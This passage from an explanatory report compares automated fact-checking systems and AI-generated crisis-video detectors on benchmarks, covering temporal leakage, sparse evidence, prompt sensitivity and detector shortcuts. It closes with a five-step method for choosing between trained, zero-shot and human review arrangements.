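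Any filter also needs an audit. In *OracleProto* (2026), another forecasting study, GPT 6.1 Sol examined 10,000 search results that had passed a filter and found later information in 137, or 1.37%. People confirmed all 137 and found no leaks in 1,000 of the others. That seems low, but a system may read 20 results for one claim. If leaks were independent, the share of claims with at least one would be

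1 − (1 − 0.0137)²⁰ = 24%

Leaks probably cluster around certain claims, so the real share of claims affected would be lower. Still, developers should publish that share as well as the share of search results affected.

### When little has been written

The amount of evidence also affects accuracy, and this effect is easy to confuse with leakage. Lu and Setiawan gave Qwen3-14B either all the documents in AVeriTeC or only those they could date to before the claim.

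| AVeriTeC claims | Earlier documents only | All documents |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier documents exist (1,152 claims) | 82.4% | 85.5% |
| No earlier documents found (1,361 claims) | 74.6% | 83.5% |
| All | 78.2% | 84.4% |

Later documents raised accuracy by about six points overall, but by only three where the model also had earlier documents. Even those three points may overstate the benefit of hindsight, because the filter that removed later documents also removed documents without a clear date. Later documents made almost no difference on a second dataset, QuanTemp++, but it contains few of them.

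The 74.6% in the second row is probably too optimistic for breaking news, because the model was given no documents for these claims but may have learned the answers in training. About 68% of AVeriTeC's true-or-false claims are false, so always answering "false" would do nearly as well if this group has a similar mix.

A system that finds little evidence should be able to answer "undecided". If Qwen had given that answer for every claim without earlier documents, its accuracy on the rest would have been 82.4% instead of 78.2%, but it would have left 54% of the claims for someone else to judge. A developer should report how many items the system decides along with its accuracy on them.

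The test set should also include true stories with hardly any coverage, such as a road closure in Lesk, matched with false ones about equally obscure events. If the system rejects both, it is treating a lack of coverage as evidence of falsehood. A person can check stories like these by phoning the council, which is often more useful than another web search.

### Trained and zero-shot systems on the same claims

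On XFacta, the zero-shot systems scored far higher than the trained detectors. Four detectors trained on older datasets, including HAMMER, scored between 52% and 57%, where guessing gives 50%. MMD-Agent with GPT-4o scored 68% after the researchers left out 284 posts with unclear answers, and their own system scored 89%. However, none of the trained detectors had been trained on recent posts from X. The comparison is therefore informative for platforms that lack suitable training data, but it doesn't show how well trained detectors could perform with that data.

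*How Robust Are Automated Fact-Checking Systems?* (Usmanova, Iklassov and colleagues, August 2026) compared nine systems on four datasets and gave trained models that advantage. The trained models learned from part of each dataset and received only the claim. The Llama models had no training on the task. SANCTUARY and AIC CTU were the two best systems in a 2025 fact-checking competition based on AVeriTeC. The table gives macro F1 for the main systems.

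| System | Evidence | AVeriTeC | SciFact | ClimateCheck | ClimateFEVER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts, trained | No | 37.1 | 39.6 | 59.5 | 36.8 |
| Longformer, trained | No | 37.8 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 29.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | No | 43.4 | 39.3 | 44.8 | 17.5 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | Yes | 43.2 | 44.9 | 32.0 | 34.7 |
| SANCTUARY | Yes | 48.2 | 70.0 | 31.5 | 38.9 |
| AIC CTU | Yes | 37.1 | 48.2 | 28.7 | 33.6 |

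SANCTUARY was easily the best on SciFact, which has biomedical claims written by experts. On ClimateCheck, which has climate claims from social media, it did much worse than a word-count model given no evidence. ClimateCheck's claims are informal and the evidence comes from nearly 400,000 scientific abstracts, so searches often return irrelevant documents. Adding retrieved documents lowered Llama 70B's accuracy on ClimateCheck by 19 points, but raised it on AVeriTeC by seven.

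This doesn't show that trained models generalise better, because they were tested on new claims from the dataset they had trained on, while the zero-shot models had not been trained on it. One of ClimateCheck's three labels is "not enough information", which depends on the evidence. A model that receives only the claim can't check the evidence, so it must be using some link between the wording and the labels. Training the word-count model on ClimateFEVER and testing it on ClimateCheck would show whether anything it learned carries over.

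Usmanova and colleagues conclude that retrieval is the main bottleneck, because giving the Llama models the correct documents raised accuracy by 14 to 22 points. Even correct documents may not be enough on ClimateCheck. Adding the published 15-point gain to Llama 70B's accuracy with retrieved documents gives about 50%, which is below both its 54% without documents and the word-count model's 60%.

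They also tested Claude Opus 4.8, a much stronger model, on small samples.

| Claude Opus 4.8, accuracy | AVeriTeC (63 claims) | ClimateCheck (55 claims) |
|---|---|---|
| Claim only | 81% | 69% |
| With retrieved documents | 38% | 60% |
| With a second search when needed | 48% | 56% |
| With the correct documents | 87% | 71% |

Retrieved documents cut Claude's accuracy on AVeriTeC by more than half, but the added errors may be answers of "not enough information" rather than wrong verdicts. The Llama models were instructed to give that answer when the evidence is insufficient. If Claude had similar instructions, it would be the right response to irrelevant documents, even though the benchmark counts it as an error. On a platform, such an answer would send the claim to a person, which does much less harm than a wrong verdict. Publishing the number of these answers would show how serious the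 drop is.

Without documents, Claude had about the same macro F1 as Longformer on ClimateCheck (60.3 to 60.7) and higher accuracy. But with only 55 claims, the margin of error on its accuracy is about 12 points either way, so the result doesn't show which is better. Label errors add to the uncertainty. Two language models examined 40 of the systems' errors, and both classed 38% as labelling mistakes or debatable cases. The researchers therefore treat differences of less than about five points as noise.

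Frontier models can also score higher because of how a benchmark was built. *SciTrue* (2026) tested models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5 on pairs of scientific claims. A combination of the three strongest models got both claims right in 72% of pairs, and a rule that used the pairing raised this to 93.5%. Claims on a real platform don't arrive in pairs, so 72% is the better guide to practical performance.

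### Crisis videos

A similar comparison on video found problems with every kind of detector. Liang, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Defend Against AI-Generated Video Attacks on Real-World Crisis Events?*, built RA-Bench from 1,830 real clips of wars, disasters and other public events. Nine video generators produced 16,056 new clips using the first frame of each real clip. Detectors have to recognise the generated footage, not decide whether a claim about it is true.

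Seven traditional detectors had AUCs of 68% to 99% on earlier benchmarks. Their average AUC on RA-Bench was between 44% and 57%, depending on the generator. With the threshold set to flag 5% of real clips, they caught about 5% of the generated ones, which is no better than flagging clips at random.

Among ten zero-shot models, Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with a balanced accuracy of about 63%. This was roughly as good as people who watched the clips, who recognised 60% of the generated ones and 72% of the real ones. GPT-5.5 labelled almost every clip real and flagged no more than 4.4% of the generated ones. When it gave a numerical rating instead, its AUC was 62%, so the ratings contained some useful information that was missing from its yes-or-no answers. A developer could use the ratings and choose a better threshold.

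Smaller models were extremely sensitive to the prompt. Qwen3.5-4B flagged 85% of generated clips when asked for a simple verdict, but only 5.5% when asked to assess several aspects of the video first. Developers should test several reasonable prompts on the same items, choose one using separate data, and repeat the test whenever they change the model.

The fine-tuned detector Skyra scored higher than Gemini, with a balanced accuracy of 69% or 70%, by relying on a shortcut. In its training data, clips that ended at exactly five seconds were more likely to have one of the two labels. When Liang and colleagues replaced the timestamps with frame numbers and left the images unchanged, Skyra's balanced accuracy fell to about 55%. BusterX++, the other fine-tuned detector, flagged fewer than 10% of generated clips from every generator.

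Detection became even harder when the researchers compressed and shrank the clips, lowered the frame rate and added a news badge, as might happen when a video spreads online. The fine-tuned detectors then flagged only 1.4% of generated clips, down from 46%. Any test of a video detector should include clips that have gone through the platform's own upload process.

### Choosing a system

Trained detectors did best where they had labelled examples from the same source as the test items, and zero-shot systems usually did better where no such examples existed. A platform's choice also depends on how many items it must check, how quickly, at what cost, and how many false alarms it can accept. The decision can proceed in five steps:

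1. Work out the tolerable false-alarm rate. If moderators can review K flags a day, out of N posts of which a share π is false, the rate can't exceed K / ((1 − π)N). With 100,000 posts, 1% of them false, and 500 reviews a day, the limit is about 0.5%.
2. Set the time limit. A decision needed before a post appears rules out most agents, which can take a minute or more. A trained detector can usually answer in time.
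3. Multiply the volume by the cost per item. At MERIT's $16 per thousand items, checking 100,000 posts a day would cost $1,600.
4. Count the recent labelled examples from the same source. With fewer than about a hundred, start with a zero-shot system. With a hundred to a thousand, fine-tune a detector and compare the two. With more, a trained detector is a strong candidate for familiar kinds of falsehood.
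5. Test the remaining candidates on the same new items, at the false-alarm rate from step 1, and choose the one that catches the most false posts. At a rate of 0.5%, even 3,000 true posts would produce only about 15 false alarms, so the test needs thousands of true posts.

| Situation | Best starting point |
|---|---|
| High volume, answers needed in seconds, many recent labels, mistakes that are easy to reverse | Trained detector |
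| Low volume, minutes or hours available, few labels, claims that depend on outside facts | Agent, with a person checking its sources |
| High volume, some delay acceptable, enough labels for a rough filter, few false alarms tolerated | Trained filter, then an agent, then a person |
| Little written about the event, or serious consequences if the verdict is wrong | A person, using the system only to collect evidence |

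The third arrangement can save a great deal of work. Suppose a filter catches 80% of false posts and wrongly flags 10% of true ones, and an agent with MERIT's published error rates checks only what the filter flags. On the feed of 100,000 posts, if the two systems' errors are independent, the results would be:

| Arrangement | False posts flagged, of 1,000 | True posts flagged, of 99,000 | Agent's daily cost |
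|---|---|---|---|
| Filter only | 800 | 9,900 | – |
| Agent only | about 790 | about 34,000 | $1,600 |
| Filter, then agent | about 630 | about 3,400 | $171 |

The combination flags far fewer true posts but misses more false ones. It would still send about 4,000 posts a day to moderators who can review 500, so this platform would need stricter thresholds or a better agent. If both systems tend to make the same mistakes, the second check will remove fewer false alarms than the table shows.

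A filter can also hide a new kind of forgery, because the agent never receives the posts that the filter lets through. Checking a random sample of those posts would catch few of the false ones. In this example, the filter lets through about 89,000 posts, of which 200 are false, so a sample of 1,000 would contain about two false posts. The platform should also send the agent posts that users have reported and posts that are spreading unusually fast, even if the filter would let them through. When moderators confirm a new kind of forgery among these posts, the developer can retrain the filter on it.
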